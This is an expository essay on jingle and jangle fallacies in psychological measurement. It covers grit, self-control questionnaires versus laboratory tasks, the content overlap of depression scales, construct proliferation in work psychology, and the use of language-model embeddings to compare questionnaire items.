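It is harder to say who committed the jangle fallacy, if the fallacy is to infer a difference from a name. In their first paper, Duckworth and colleagues gave a reason for distinguishing grit from conscientiousness and acknowledged that the two overlap. The inference is easier to find in how schools later used grit. NPR reported in 2016 that American school districts were writing grit lessons, and tests for holding schools accountable, on the understanding that grit is a skill. Psychologists regard conscientiousness as a trait that tends to rise with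 age but may not respond to direct teaching. If perseverance is the same thing as productiveness, what psychologists know about changing one applies to the other, and a new name is no reason to expect better results.

Schmidt and colleagues note that some researchers consider grit malleable but conscientiousness a stable trait. They cite a grit programme in elementary schools that improved mathematics results two and a half years later, but the study did not test whether the children's grit had changed.

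In *Beyond standardized measures*, Schammler, Persike and Weber (2026) tested a one-day course on grit, self-discipline and three other qualities, and interpreted the results for grit and self-discipline together instead of counting them as independent evidence. Their grit scale, which covered only perseverance, correlated .76 with their self-discipline scale before the course. The 41 German pupils who took the course showed no significant change in any of the five qualities compared with 46 who did not, though the groups were too small to rule out an effect. The study did not measure conscientiousness, so it can't show whether grit is distinct from it.

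## Self-control measured by questionnaires and by laboratory tasks

The self-discipline scale in Schammler and colleagues' study is one of more than a hundred questionnaires that psychologists have written about self-control or its opposite, impulsivity. They also use both names for laboratory tasks in which people press buttons as fast as they can or wait for a treat. Questionnaire scores are almost unrelated to task scores, though people who describe themselves as self-controlled should do well on the tasks if both measure the same thing. This makes self-control one of the clearest candidates for a jingle fallacy in psychology.

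### What a questionnaire and a task record

June Tangney and two colleagues published the Self-Control Scale in 2004. Its short version has 13 statements, such as "I am able to work effectively toward long-term goals", and people rate their agreement with each on a five-point scale. Scores are stable. *Thinking in action*, which used a German translation, reports a correlation of .82 between scores taken seven weeks apart. To rate the statement about long-term goals, people have to summarize months or years of their own behavior, so the score is their opinion of their own habits.

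The Stroop task is scored from response times rather than people's opinions of themselves. In the version used by Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, a word appears on a screen in red, blue, green or yellow letters, and the person presses a key for the colour of the letters. The word "red" in blue letters slows people down because they read it automatically and it corresponds to the wrong key. Each person completed 240 trials in which word and colour conflicted, 240 in which they matched, and 240 with neutral words such as "ship". The score is the average response time when word and colour conflict minus the average when they match. Someone who averages 720 milliseconds on conflicting trials and 650 on matching ones has a Stroop effect of 70 milliseconds, and a small effect counts as good control.

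In the stop-signal task, people press one key for a square and another for a circle, but on a quarter of the trials a tone signals them not to press. The computer lengthens the tone's delay by 50 milliseconds after each success and shortens it by 50 milliseconds after each failure, until the person stops about half the time. Subtracting the average delay from the person's average response time gives an estimate of how long they take to stop.

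Delay of gratification tasks offer a small reward now or a larger one later. In the best-known version, a preschool child who resists eating one marshmallow gets two.

Duckworth and Kern (2011), in *A meta-analysis of the convergent validity of self-control measures*, defend the shared name because they see all these measures as concerned with "voluntary self-governance in the service of personally valued goals and standards". That description fits a dieter better than it fits a student naming the colours of letters, because the student has no personal stake in the answers.

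### How well the scores agree

Duckworth (the psychologist who proposed grit) and Kern collected 236 studies, covering 282 samples and 33,564 people, that gave people at least two different measures of self-control. The table below gives the average correlations between measures, without correction for random error. Stroop and stop-signal are classed as "executive function" tasks, which measure the mental processes that direct attention and behaviour towards a goal. Where a row and column have the same name, the figure is for two different measures of that kind.

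| | Executive function tasks | Delay tasks | Self-report questionnaires | Questionnaires about someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive function tasks | .15 | .11 | .10 | .14 |
| Delay tasks | – | .21 | .15 | .21 |
| Self-report questionnaires | – | – | .50 | .48 |
| Questionnaires about someone else | – | – | – | .54 |

People's ratings of their own self-control correlate .48 with ratings by parents, teachers and others who know them, so flattering or gloomy views of oneself can't fully explain why questionnaires agree. Laboratory tasks correlate much more weakly, even with each other. Scores on one executive function task correlate .15 with scores on another, about the same as with teachers' ratings (.14).

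The average correlation across all types of measure was .27, and Duckworth and Kern concluded that self-control is "a coherent but multidimensional construct". The average is a poor basis for that conclusion because it mixes correlations of about .50 with correlations of about .10. Their better argument is that questionnaires and tests agree no better for other constructs. People's reports of their memory problems correlate .13 with memory tests, and reports of attention problems correlate .06 with attention tests. This comparison shows that the gap is normal in psychology, but not that the names are right, since "memory problems" and "attention problems" might be jingles too.

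*Measurement of Constructs Using Self-Report and Behavioral Lab Tasks* combined 27 published studies that compared questionnaires with lab tasks as measures of impulsivity. The average correlation between the two was about .10.

A meta-analysis has to combine different people, tasks and questionnaires. In 2019 Ian Eisenberg and colleagues avoided this by giving one long battery to 522 people, 150 of whom repeated it two to eight months later. *Measuring self-regulation in everyday life* counts 22 questionnaires and 37 task measures in the battery, and describes the questionnaires' prediction of real-life outcomes as modest. Eisenberg's team reported in *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data* that the tasks and questionnaires had minimal relation to each other, and that the questionnaires predicted real-life outcomes better than the tasks did.

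The evidence for tasks is more favorable in *Toward a theory of distinct types of "impulsive" behaviors* (Sharma, Markon and Clark, 2014). This meta-analysis also found low to very low correlations between questionnaires and tasks, but each kind of measure predicted problems such as substance use, gambling and delinquency, and the two together predicted them better than either alone. Random error might explain such an improvement for grit and conscientiousness, but it can't explain this one, because two measures of the same trait would correlate far more than these do.

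More recent studies still find that questionnaires and laboratory tasks agree poorly. *How do trait self-control constructs and discounting relate to each other* (2026) compared questionnaires with measures of discounting, which estimate how much less people value a reward when they have to wait for it. Economists often treat one such measure, present bias, as a sign of poor self-control. The questionnaires correlated moderately with each other, but the discounting measures correlated weakly or very weakly with the questionnaires and with each other.

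### How much of the gap is noise

Tasks might measure the same trait as questionnaires but measure it badly. Hedge and colleagues tested how consistently tasks rank people by giving two groups of students, about 100 in total, the same tasks twice, three weeks apart. The Stroop effect had a reliability of .60 in one group and .66 in the other, and stopping time had reliabilities of .36 and .49. The same students also filled in an impulsivity questionnaire, and the reliabilities of its five parts ranged from .70 to .89.

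These results seem odd because the Stroop effect is one of the most dependable findings in psychology. In one large replication project, every attempt to reproduce it succeeded. But experimenters value a task in which almost everyone shows an effect of similar size, and such a task is bad at ranking people. Hedge and colleagues call this the reliability paradox. For example, if people's true Stroop effects and random error both have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, each has a variance of 400, so reliability is 400 divided by 800, or .50. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 40, reliability would be .80 with the same error.

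Subtracting one response time from another makes a task's scores less reliable. In the flanker task, people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. In the first group of students, response times had reliabilities of .74 when the arrows agreed and .66 when they conflicted, but the difference between them had a reliability of only .40. The subtraction removed people's general speed, which is stable, and kept the random error from both conditions.

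So noise is a real problem, but it can't account for most of the gap between tasks and questionnaires. Duckworth and Kern found that Stroop tasks correlated .12 with self-report questionnaires. Taking reliabilities of .63 for the task and .80 for the questionnaire, the usual correction gives

$$\frac{.12}{\sqrt{.63 \times .80}} = .17$$

Many studies use far fewer trials than Hedge and colleagues did, so their scores are probably noisier. Even with a task reliability of .30, the corrected correlation would be only .24. The correlation for stopping time is somewhat higher, rising from .17 to .29. The average executive function task correlates .10 with self-report, and for the true correlation to be .70, the task's reliability would have to be below .03, which is too low for anyone to use it.

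Correcting for random error raises the correlation more for some pairs of tasks. In the go/no-go task, people press a key for most letters but must hold back for one. Errors on this task correlated .52 with stopping time, and Hedge and colleagues estimate that the correlation would be .90 without random error, so the two tasks may well measure the same ability. Stopping time and the Stroop effect probably reflect different abilities, since they correlated −.06 before correction and −.11 after it.

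The usual correction for measurement error removes only error that changes from one session to the next. A Stroop score also reflects stable skills that have little to do with self-control, such as how readily someone reads a word. Averaging scores from different tasks reduces the influence of these skills. Duckworth and Kern describe a study in which children's average scores on three executive function tasks correlated .22 with other people's ratings of them, and their average scores on six tasks correlated .30.

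We can estimate where this improvement would end by using the correlation between different tasks in place of reliability. With the figures from the table, the average of a very large number of tasks would correlate

$$\frac{.10}{\sqrt{.15}} = .26$$

with a single self-report questionnaire. Averaging a large number of questionnaires as well would raise this to .37, or to .49 for questionnaires about someone else. These are rough figures, because the averages in the table come from different samples. They suggest that single scores make the two kinds of measure look less related than they are. But even .49 means that they share only about a quarter of their variance, which is far too little for one to stand in for the other.

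*Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes better versions of the flanker, Simon and Stroop tasks, which encourage people to process the conflicting information. A flanker task and a combined Simon and Stroop task gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials each. Such scores might agree better with questionnaires, but the calculations above give little reason to expect a large improvement.

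### What the tasks have in common

Even if laboratory tasks correlate with each other, what they share may not be self-control. Molloy, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that it is in *Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing*. They reanalysed the Stroop and flanker data from Hedge and colleagues, and the Stroop and Simon data from Eisenberg's battery. (In the Simon task, people press a left or right key according to the colour of a box, which may appear on the side opposite the correct key.) Their statistical model uses the speed and accuracy of every response to estimate several quantities for each person. Some are general, such as how efficiently the person gathers evidence for the right answer and how much evidence they need before responding, while others are specific to conflict, such as how much the irrelevant word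 or position slows them down.

The model accounts for measurement error directly, so noise should not lower the correlations. The quantities specific to conflict still had average correlations between tasks of only .01, −.01 and .05, compared with .18 for efficiency and .28 for caution. In a further sample, efficiency and caution also correlated with performance on a task without conflict, in which people judge whether a screen contains more or fewer than 50 asterisks.

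The tasks may therefore share a general way of making quick decisions that has little to do with resisting anything. This interpretation is tentative. The correlation of .18 is small, and the evidence for a positive correlation in efficiency was weak in three of the four datasets, probably because those samples had only 103 to 151 people. If the interpretation is right, even the .49 estimated above may overstate how well the tasks measure self-control, since a teacher may think that quick, accurate pupils are more self-controlled.

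Wortha, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education*, describe "self-control" as a jingle for similar reasons. Some researchers use the term for the narrow process of inhibiting an impulse, and others for a broad trait that overlaps heavily with conscientiousness. Self-control questionnaires may have more in common with grit questionnaires than with self-control tasks.

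### Habits and best efforts

Laboratory tasks also measure what people can do for a few minutes when they try, while questionnaires record what they say they usually do. Hedge and colleagues told their students to be as fast and accurate as possible, and an experimenter stayed in the room to check that they followed instructions. A person may be very quick to stop pressing a key in such a task and still overeat every evening.

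This difference does not seem to explain most of the gap. If it did, delay tasks should agree with questionnaires much better than executive function tasks do, because people choosing between ten dollars now and thirty next month are not trying to give a correct answer. But delay tasks correlate only slightly better with self-report questionnaires, at .15 compared with .10 for executive function tasks.

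*Decomposing Self-Control* reports a task in which people must pursue a goal despite aversion, temptation and distraction. Total scores on the task correlated .19 with self-reported self-control, and the temptation part seemed to produce most of that correlation. The same people's results on conventional tasks, including the Stroop, were not significantly related to their questionnaire scores. This suggests that the correlation depends partly on what people have to resist, though .19 is still low.

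Confusing habits with best efforts affects theory. People who score high on self-control questionnaires tend to get better grades and have better health. In laboratory research, self-control often means suppressing a response. Only the shared name connects the questionnaire findings to this laboratory definition, so together they don't show that self-controlled people do well because they are good at suppressing their impulses.

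Psychologists have used a brain response that follows mistakes on laboratory tasks as a measure of self-regulation. *Longitudinal evidence that Event Related Potential measures of self-regulation do not predict everyday goal pursuit* found that this response did not predict how people pursued their goals in daily life, whereas scores on a self-control questionnaire correlated with progress towards long-term goals.

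Researchers have since paid more attention to what people do before they need to suppress an urge. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a model, proposed by Duckworth and colleagues in 2016, in which people can choose their situation, change it, direct their attention elsewhere, think about the temptation differently or, as the last step, inhibit their response. A student who leaves her phone in another room may work all afternoon without having to suppress the urge to pick it up. She would deserve a high score on a self-control questionnaire, but the stop-signal task would not measure the strategy she used. A school that drilled its pupils on stop-signal tasks to make them more like her would be committing the jingle fallacy, because it would be treating two different things as one on the grounds that both are called self-control.

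### Whether to keep the word "impulsivity"

Justin Strickland and Matthew Johnson, researchers at Johns Hopkins University, would prefer to drop "impulsivity" as a name for behaviour or personality. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychologists* (2020), a press release about their work, researchers have applied the word to impatience, poor attention, risk-taking and hair-trigger responses, although these arise through different brain processes and go with different clinical conditions. The standard American manual of mental disorders also defines impulsive behaviour differently for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and antisocial personality disorder. Johnson argues that different traits can lead to the same bad result and still be as distinct as height and selfishness.

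Other researchers think the umbrella term refers to something real. Neuroscience News reports a study that extracted a general factor from a wide range of impulsivity measures, much as intelligence researchers extract one from mental tests. The factor was more stable over three months than any single measure and predicted impulsive behaviour well. The researchers concluded that impulsivity is a valid and useful construct, and wrote a new scale for it that works with as few as ten questions.

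A stable factor that predicts behaviour is good evidence that the measures with high loadings have something in common, but weaker evidence that the factor's name applies to every measure in the analysis. Suppose, as in Duckworth and Kern's averages, that questionnaires correlate .50 with each other and a task correlates .10 with them. A single factor that accounts for the correlations among the questionnaires would have a loading of about .71 on each questionnaire and .14 (.10 divided by .71) on the task. It would account for half the variance in a questionnaire but only 2 percent of the variance in the task. Naming the factor "impulsivity" would be reasonable for the questionnaires but would give no support to using the same name for the task.

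Even questionnaires don't all measure the same kind of impulsivity. In 2001 Stephen Whiteside and Donald Lynam ran a factor analysis on students' answers to several of them and found four factors, which they named urgency ("I have trouble controlling my impulses"), lack of premeditation, lack of perseverance ("I tend to give up easily") and sensation seeking ("I'll try anything once"). When Duckworth and Kern sorted questionnaires into these four groups, only sensation seeking was clearly distinct. Its questionnaires correlated .48 with each other and .36 to .40 with the rest. This makes sense because liking excitement is a source of temptation, whereas planning and perseverance help people resist it. But the other three factors were hard to tell apart, so replacing "impulsivity" with four names might create a few jangle fallacies.

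Wortha and colleagues think jingles are often easier to deal with than jangles, since researchers only have to divide a mixed construct into more precise ones. But researchers disagree about how to divide impulsivity. *Impulsive dispositions and alcohol* describes two attempts. Sharma and colleagues arrived at four traits and four kinds of task performance. Another group arrived at three domains: impulsive choice, impulsive action and impulsive personality. The second model largely reflected the type of measure, with all the personality questionnaires loading together, so it may have sorted the tests by format more than by what they measure.

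"Impulsivity" is a bad name for a result, because a reader can't tell from it whether people gave up easily, preferred ten dollars now to a larger sum later, or took 30 milliseconds longer to stop pressing a key. It is still a convenient heading for a literature search or a textbook chapter.

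## Depression scales with different symptoms

Depression scales look much more alike than self-control questionnaires and reaction-time tasks do. Nearly all of them add up a patient's or clinician's ratings of symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep. But the list of symptoms differs from scale to scale, so two totals called "depression severity" can combine rather different symptoms.

Researchers have published more than 280 measures of depression over the past century. Fried, Flake and Robinaugh (2022), in *Revisiting the theoretical and methodological foundations of depression measurement*, explain the differences among the best-known scales by the purposes of the people who wrote them:

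| Scale | Who gives the ratings | Basis for the choice of symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression | Clinician | Max Hamilton's experience with severely depressed hospital patients; many observable signs, such as weight loss and slow speech |
| Beck Depression Inventory | Patient | Aaron Beck's theory of depression, in which feelings of worthlessness and pessimism are central |
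| Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale (CES-D) | Respondent | Screening of the general population; includes feeling lonely or bothered |
| Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale | Clinician | Symptoms that improve during treatment |

Montgomery and Åsberg started from a longer scale and dropped the items on which 64 patients had not improved significantly after taking antidepressants. This made their scale sensitive to the effects of such drugs, but it also excluded any symptom the drugs did not relieve, however much it troubled the patients.

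### Fifty-two symptoms in seven scales

Fried (2017), in *The 52 symptoms of major depression*, examined how much such scales overlap in the symptoms they cover by comparing the four above with the Zung Self-Rating Depression Scale, the Inventory of Depressive Symptoms and a shorter version of that inventory. Without involving patients, Fried identified which symptom each question was about and then checked which scales covered it.

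Some questions cover one specific symptom, and others combine several. For example, the Inventory of Depressive Symptoms has a question about sleeping too much. The Beck inventory covers this only through a general question about sleep problems, and the Zung scale does not cover it. The share of symptoms covered by combined questions ranged from 22 percent in one scale to 90 percent in another.

Peters and Crutzen (2024) report in *Knowing What We're Talking About* that the seven depression scales had 125 questions between them, covering 52 different symptoms. Of those symptoms, 21 (40 percent) appeared in only one scale, and 6 (12 percent) appeared in all seven.

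Fried measured the overlap between each pair of scales with the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{number of symptoms in both scales}}{\text{number of symptoms in either scale}}$$

The index is 0 if two scales have no symptoms in common and 1 if they cover the same ones. Suppose scale A covers sad mood, loss of interest, fatigue, insomnia, guilt and poor concentration, while scale B covers sad mood, loss of interest, fatigue, crying and self-dislike. They share three of the eight symptoms, so the index is 3/8, or .38. The real scales had an average overlap of .36, and pairs ranged from .26 to .61.

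Two scales can have a low value simply because one is longer than the other. If one scale covers nine symptoms and another covers the same nine plus nine more, the index is 9/18, or .50, even though the longer scale includes every symptom in the shorter one. The highest possible value is the number of symptoms in the shorter scale divided by the number in the longer. Differences in length therefore account for part of the low average, but not all of it. The CES-D has 20 questions, about as many as the Beck and Zung scales, yet Fried and colleagues report that half of its items appear in none of the other six scales.

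Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a low Jaccard index. *Systematic Item Content and Overlap Analysis*, a study of sleep questionnaires, follows earlier work in using a statistics textbook's rule of thumb, under which .36 is "weak". A comparison with chance is more informative. Each symptom appeared in three of the seven scales on average, so an average scale covered about 22 of the 52. If seven scales each drew 22 symptoms from the list at random, their average overlap would be about .27, which is not far below .36. But random draws would put only about six symptoms in just one scale, and usually none in all seven. Fried found 21 symptoms in just one scale and 6 in all seven, so the real scales share a small core, and several add symptoms of their own.

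Fried published a correction to the paper in 2020, and the reported figures differ slightly. The lowest average overlap of any one scale with the others is .27 in the original abstract and .31 in the 2022 review.

### What happens when trials treat the scales as interchangeable

Researchers usually measure depression with one scale and then commit the jingle fallacy by drawing conclusions about depression in general. Meta-analyses have a similar problem because they combine trials that used different scales. Converting every result into standard deviations gives the trials a common unit, but the scales still ask about different symptoms. For example, the Hamilton scale has three questions about insomnia, so a drug that only helped people sleep would lower the Hamilton total more than the total on a similar scale with one such question.

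The choice of scale also affects comparisons between kinds of treatment. Fried and colleagues cite a review of clinical trials which found that drug trials mostly use clinicians' ratings, especially the Hamilton and Montgomery–Åsberg scales, while trials of behavioural treatments mostly use patients' own ratings, especially the nine-question Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9). Clinicians' ratings show larger improvements than patients' ratings do. A drug could therefore appear to work better than a behavioural treatment even if patients improved equally on both.

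Different symptoms are only one possible reason for that gap. A parent who is up all night with a newborn may report a sleep problem on a questionnaire, but a clinician may not count it as a symptom of depression. Patients may also be more candid on paper than in an interview.

In medical research, the choice of scale can determine whether depression appears to be linked to another variable. *Disentangling depression in women with diabetes* reports that the associations between depression and markers of inflammation, including the immune-system protein interleukin-4, depended on how the researchers measured depression. If they had used only one scale, they could not have discovered this and might have reported that scale's result as a fact about depression.

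Trials of treatments for adolescent depression are hard to compare because they measure outcomes differently. Fried and colleagues cite a review that found 19 different primary outcome measures across 30 such trials.

### What a high correlation between totals shows

Two arithmetic tests can measure the same ability without sharing any questions. One can argue that depression scales work the same way. If depression is a single condition that causes all the symptoms, any reasonable selection of them will measure it. On this view, a low Jaccard index proves little, and the scales are interchangeable as long as their totals agree.

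The argument is reasonable, but it requires the totals to agree more closely than they do. According to Fried and colleagues, correlations between depression scales are often only about .5, and regularly much lower. If two scales correlate at .50 and each has a reliability of .80, the correlation corrected for measurement error is .63, which leaves about 60 percent of the variance unshared.

Correlations can be much higher in samples that include healthy people, for a reason that has little to do with which symptoms a scale covers. Suppose two scales correlate only .40 among depressed patients and .40 among healthy people, and that patients score three standard deviations higher than healthy people on both. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the difference between the groups adds ½ × ½ × 3², or 2.25, to the variance of each scale and to what the scales share. The correlation becomes

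$$\frac{.40 + 2.25}{1 + 2.25} = .82$$

This high correlation shows that both scales can distinguish ill people from well people, but not that they would rank patients in the same order of severity or that patients with equal totals have the same symptoms. A public health agency could probably use either scale to find out whether depression in a city has increased since last year, but a psychiatrist who wants to know which of two patients is more ill might get opposite answers from the two scales.

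Real data show a similar effect within single scales. Coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the different questions on a scale, is usually above .7 in the general population and often much lower among patients. In drug trials, the Hamilton scale's alpha often rises from about .4 to .8 within weeks as patients recover, even though the questions stay the same. A likely explanation is that everyone is seriously ill at the start of a trial, whereas a few weeks later some patients are well and others are not, so those who score high on one question tend to score high on the others.

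Patients with the same diagnosis can have very different symptoms. Fried and colleagues describe a study of 3,703 people with major depression that found more than 1,000 combinations of symptoms, about half of which occurred in only one person. The standard American manual requires five of nine criteria for the diagnosis, so any two patients share at least one. But two patients can both meet the sleep criterion when one lies awake and the other sleeps twelve hours a day.

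*A factor analytic comparison of three commonly used depression scales* tested the Hamilton, Montgomery–Åsberg and Beck scales on 1,014 inpatients with major depression. Factor analysis found four factors in each of the two clinician-rated scales and three in the self-rated Beck inventory. When the researchers analysed all the questions together, the patients' own ratings seemed to reflect a separate dimension of the illness. They concluded that the two kinds of rating complement each other.

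The comparison with arithmetic tests also depends on depression being a single cause of all the symptoms. Fried and colleagues doubt this, because individual symptoms have different risk factors, are linked to different biological markers and impair people's lives to different degrees. They discuss an alternative theory in which symptoms cause one another, as when insomnia leads to poor concentration. If that theory is right, a scale that omits insomnia misses part of the condition, and a question about another symptom cannot make up for it.

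### How the choice of categories changes the overlap

Fried's count of 52 symptoms depends on judgements about which symptoms are the same. *Content overlap of 91 dystonia symptoms*, which applied Fried's method to a movement disorder, lists the lack of an objective way to compare questions as a limitation. Both studies counted doubtful cases as similar, which tends to make the overlap look larger.

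Broader categories can raise the overlap considerably. In the invented example, a coder could count crying as sad mood and combine guilt and self-dislike into "negative view of oneself". Scales A and B would then share four symptoms out of six, and the index would rise from .38 to .67 even though the questions stayed the same.

*Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires* (Böke, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same seven scales, using a language model, GPT-3.5, to assign each question to a symptom. This produced only 20 symptoms and an average overlap of .57, compared with .36 in Fried's analysis. The Hamilton scale had the least in common with the others, whereas Fried had found this for the CES-D. Six symptoms again appeared in all seven scales, but only two were unique to one scale: feelings of punishment in the Beck inventory and hypochondria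 in the Hamilton scale.

The method is less independent of observers than the paper's title suggests. The model chose from a list of symptoms that clinical experts had drawn up from the diagnostic manual and then extended, and the length of the list strongly affects the overlap. The experts' choices also matched one another more closely than the model's choices matched theirs. Böke and colleagues acknowledge that their smaller number of symptoms probably explains the higher overlap. Neither .36 nor .57 is therefore a definitive figure for the overlap of these scales, but even at .57, over two fifths of an average pair's symptoms are unshared.

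The index also ignores how much each symptom contributes to the total. Two scales count as a perfect match on insomnia even if one has three questions about it and the other has one, although a drug that only improves sleep would affect their totals differently.

Other researchers have found low overlap in questionnaires on topics besides depression. *The 83 symptoms of tinnitus* compared eight questionnaires about the burden of ringing in the ears and found that 41 of the 83 symptoms appeared in only one. *Measuring general mental health in early‐mid adolescence* compared measures with different labels, such as life satisfaction and quality of life, and found an average overlap of .23. Only 14 pairs had an overlap above .50, and in 10 of those the two measures came from different domains, so a shared label was a poor guide to shared content in these questionnaires.

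### One standard scale or several

A shared scale would make studies comparable, and the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, two large funders of medical research, have moved to make the PHQ-9 a universal measure of depression. Fried and colleagues object that no scale suits every purpose. Hamilton, for instance, meant his scale only for measuring severity in patients who already had a diagnosis, but researchers now commonly use it to separate depressed people from healthy ones. A universal scale would also leave the same symptoms out of every study. In a survey of more than 3,000 patients, carers and health professionals, many named mental pain as an important feature of depression, but the common scales do not cover it.

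*Disentangling depression in women with diabetes* describes the newer PROMIS Depression scale as more rigorous than the CES-D or the PHQ-9, but notes that it may miss fatigue, poor sleep and trouble thinking because it focuses on low mood and loss of pleasure.

Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, recommend giving people several scales and trusting a result only if it holds across them. This takes more of patients' time, but it directly tests the assumption that the scales are interchangeable. Peters and Crutzen see some value in competing definitions of a construct, provided researchers publish them in full. They complain that a common name usually hides the differences.

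Hidden differences between scales are probably common in research on emotions, where many scales have no documented origin. In 2017 Aaron Weidman, Conor Steckler and Jessica Tracy reviewed this research and coded 356 instances of measurement. *Measurement Schmeasurement* (Flake and Fried, 2020) reports that 69 percent of these, or about 246, came with no reference to earlier research or a systematic development process. Readers therefore often have little besides a scale's name to tell them what it measures, although the figure alone does not prove that two scales for "pride" measure different things.

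## Mapping thousands of psychological constructs by the wording of their items

Depression researchers disagree about which symptoms to count, but they keep returning to the same few scales, which is rare in psychology. Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, report that psychologists use most measures only once or twice. Of the seven measures with more than 10,000 recorded uses, four are depression scales: the Hamilton scale, the PHQ-9 and two versions of the Beck inventory. The title refers to an old joke that psychologists treat measures like toothbrushes, because nobody wants to use anyone else's.

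Researchers tested whether the names "grit" and "self-control" were misleading by giving people several measures and correlating the scores. Nobody could do this for every construct in psychology, so some researchers now use language models to compare the wording of questionnaire items instead.

### How many constructs there are

In *A Fragmented Field*, Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) combined two databases in which the American Psychological Association has tracked constructs, measures and studies for 30 years. Psychologists published thousands of new constructs and measures each year, and their choices among them became more scattered over time. Wulff and Mata report that the association's test database contains more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures. If each measure covered one construct, only about 5,000 constructs could have a second measure, which researchers need to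 check whether measures of the same construct agree.

A simple count gives a questionnaire that one student used once the same weight as the Beck inventory. An online supplement, *A fragmented field*, therefore reports an index called Hill–Shannon diversity:

$$D = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is one measure's share of all recorded uses. If psychologists used four measures equally often, $D$ would be 4. If one of the four had 97 percent of the uses and the others 1 percent each, $D$ would be about 1.2. For psychology as a whole it is about 1,626, so use is as scattered as it would be among 1,626 equally popular measures. Personality and social psychology has the highest value of the five subfields in the supplement, at 919, and cognitive psychology has the lowest, at 132.

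These figures do not measure how many of the constructs are redundant or how many names are misleading. Elson and colleagues counted 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire", 15 called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale". Possible jangles are much harder to find than shared names, because a researcher has to know which two names to compare, and 38,000 constructs form about 722 million pairs.

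### Satisfaction, commitment and engagement at work

Work psychologists have argued about redundant constructs for longer than most psychologists. Hartman quotes "All in all, I am satisfied with my job" from a measure of job satisfaction, and "I am enthusiastic about my job" and "My job inspires me" from a measure of work engagement. The ideas differ, since a night watchman may be satisfied with a quiet job that does not inspire him. But a questionnaire can separate the two only if there are enough people like the watchman and they answer the two sets of questions differently.

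In *Read my lips*, Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2026) think that researchers are usually good at writing distinct definitions, and that redundancy shows up later, in people's answers. One reason is that the experts who check new questions notice distinctions that employees do not. For example, a questionnaire on "transformational" leadership includes a question about whether a supervisor considers the ethical consequences of decisions. One on "servant" leadership covers whether the supervisor holds employees to high ethical standards, and one on "ethical" leadership covers whether the supervisor sets an ethical example. An employee who thinks the boss is a decent person will probably agree with all three.

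Measurement error can then hide the redundancy, even after the usual correction. Suppose that satisfaction and commitment were really one attitude, which supplied 70 percent of the variance in each questionnaire. Another 15 percent comes from people's reactions to that questionnaire's particular wording, and the last 15 percent is random error. The two questionnaires would correlate .70. Coefficient alpha would put the reliability of each at about .85, because a reaction to the wording affects all of a questionnaire's answers and so makes them more consistent. The corrected correlation would be

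$$\frac{.70}{.85} = .82$$

and a researcher might conclude that about a third of the variance in commitment has nothing to do with satisfaction. A second satisfaction questionnaire, with its own wording, would expose the mistake. It would correlate only .70 with the first satisfaction questionnaire, so two measures with the same name would agree no better than two with different names. Using .70 as the reliability gives a corrected correlation of 1.00. Bowling and colleagues accordingly recommend at least two measures of each construct wherever possible, and data from at least two points in time, so that a passing mood does not count as part of the attitude.

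Measuring different constructs with the same method can also make them look redundant. If a general tendency to give favourable answers accounted for 20 percent of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated questionnaires, their scores would correlate .20. A high correlation between two self-reports is therefore ambiguous until researchers have collected them at different times or obtained ratings from someone else, such as a colleague.

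Commitment also illustrates the opposite problem. Psychologists divide it into affective commitment (attachment to the organisation), normative commitment (a feeling of obligation to stay) and continuance commitment (what the employee would lose by leaving). Hartman cites a meta-analysis in which the first two correlated about .63, while continuance commitment was much more weakly related to either. Affective and normative commitment share about 40 percent of their variance, enough that some researchers doubt they are separate. Continuance commitment has little in common with them besides the word, so employees described as "highly committed" may be devoted to their company or unable to afford to resign.

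Employers pay for surveys based on these distinctions. Bowling and colleagues advise organisations that already survey job satisfaction to be sceptical about also buying engagement surveys, and they quote a 2010 review which found that engagement researchers were offering "little new". An article published by SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists, lists vendors with something to sell among the reasons new constructs appear.

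### A moratorium on new constructs

Bowling and colleagues want work psychology to stop introducing constructs until its journals have better ways of checking them. The number of constructs in the field has more than doubled since 2013. Under their proposed rules, anyone introducing a construct would have to compare it with all plausible competitors, relate it to outcomes, correct fully for measurement error and repeat the result in several datasets. They also suggest that researchers who disagree about a construct design a study together.

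The proposal is mainly a response to incentives. A paper that introduces a construct can attract thousands of citations, and Bowling and colleagues give the first grit paper as one example. A researcher who shows that a construct is redundant may struggle to publish the result and may offend people who built careers on the construct. But Bowling and colleagues do not assume bad faith. They mention the dinosaur *Dracorex hogwartsia*, which palaeontologists named as a new species in the 2000s and later recognised as a young *Pachycephalosaurus*.

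A moratorium would prevent new jangles but leave the existing ones in place. It might also produce jingles. Building on older ideas about job insecurity, psychologists have recently introduced constructs for workers' fears that artificial intelligence will replace them. Under a moratorium, they would have to publish this work as "job insecurity", and readers might take the results to be about ordinary layoffs. A published reply, *Measure proliferation as a compounding threat to our future*, accepts the diagnosis but adds that psychologists also have too many measures for each construct, which a ban on new constructs would not address.

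### How a language model compares questionnaires

In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) looked for both fallacies in the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of 4,452 statements arranged into 459 scales. Philosophers use "taxonomic incommensurability" to mean the difficulty of comparing theories that divide the same subject in different ways.

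They first used a language model to convert each statement into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. They had trained the model further on 200,000 pairs of personality statements, using answers from large surveys, so that statements would get similar embeddings if people's answers to them were strongly related. They then averaged the embeddings of each scale's statements to get an embedding for the scale. They also used the model to create embeddings for the 277 labels in the collection, such as "orderliness" and "warmth".

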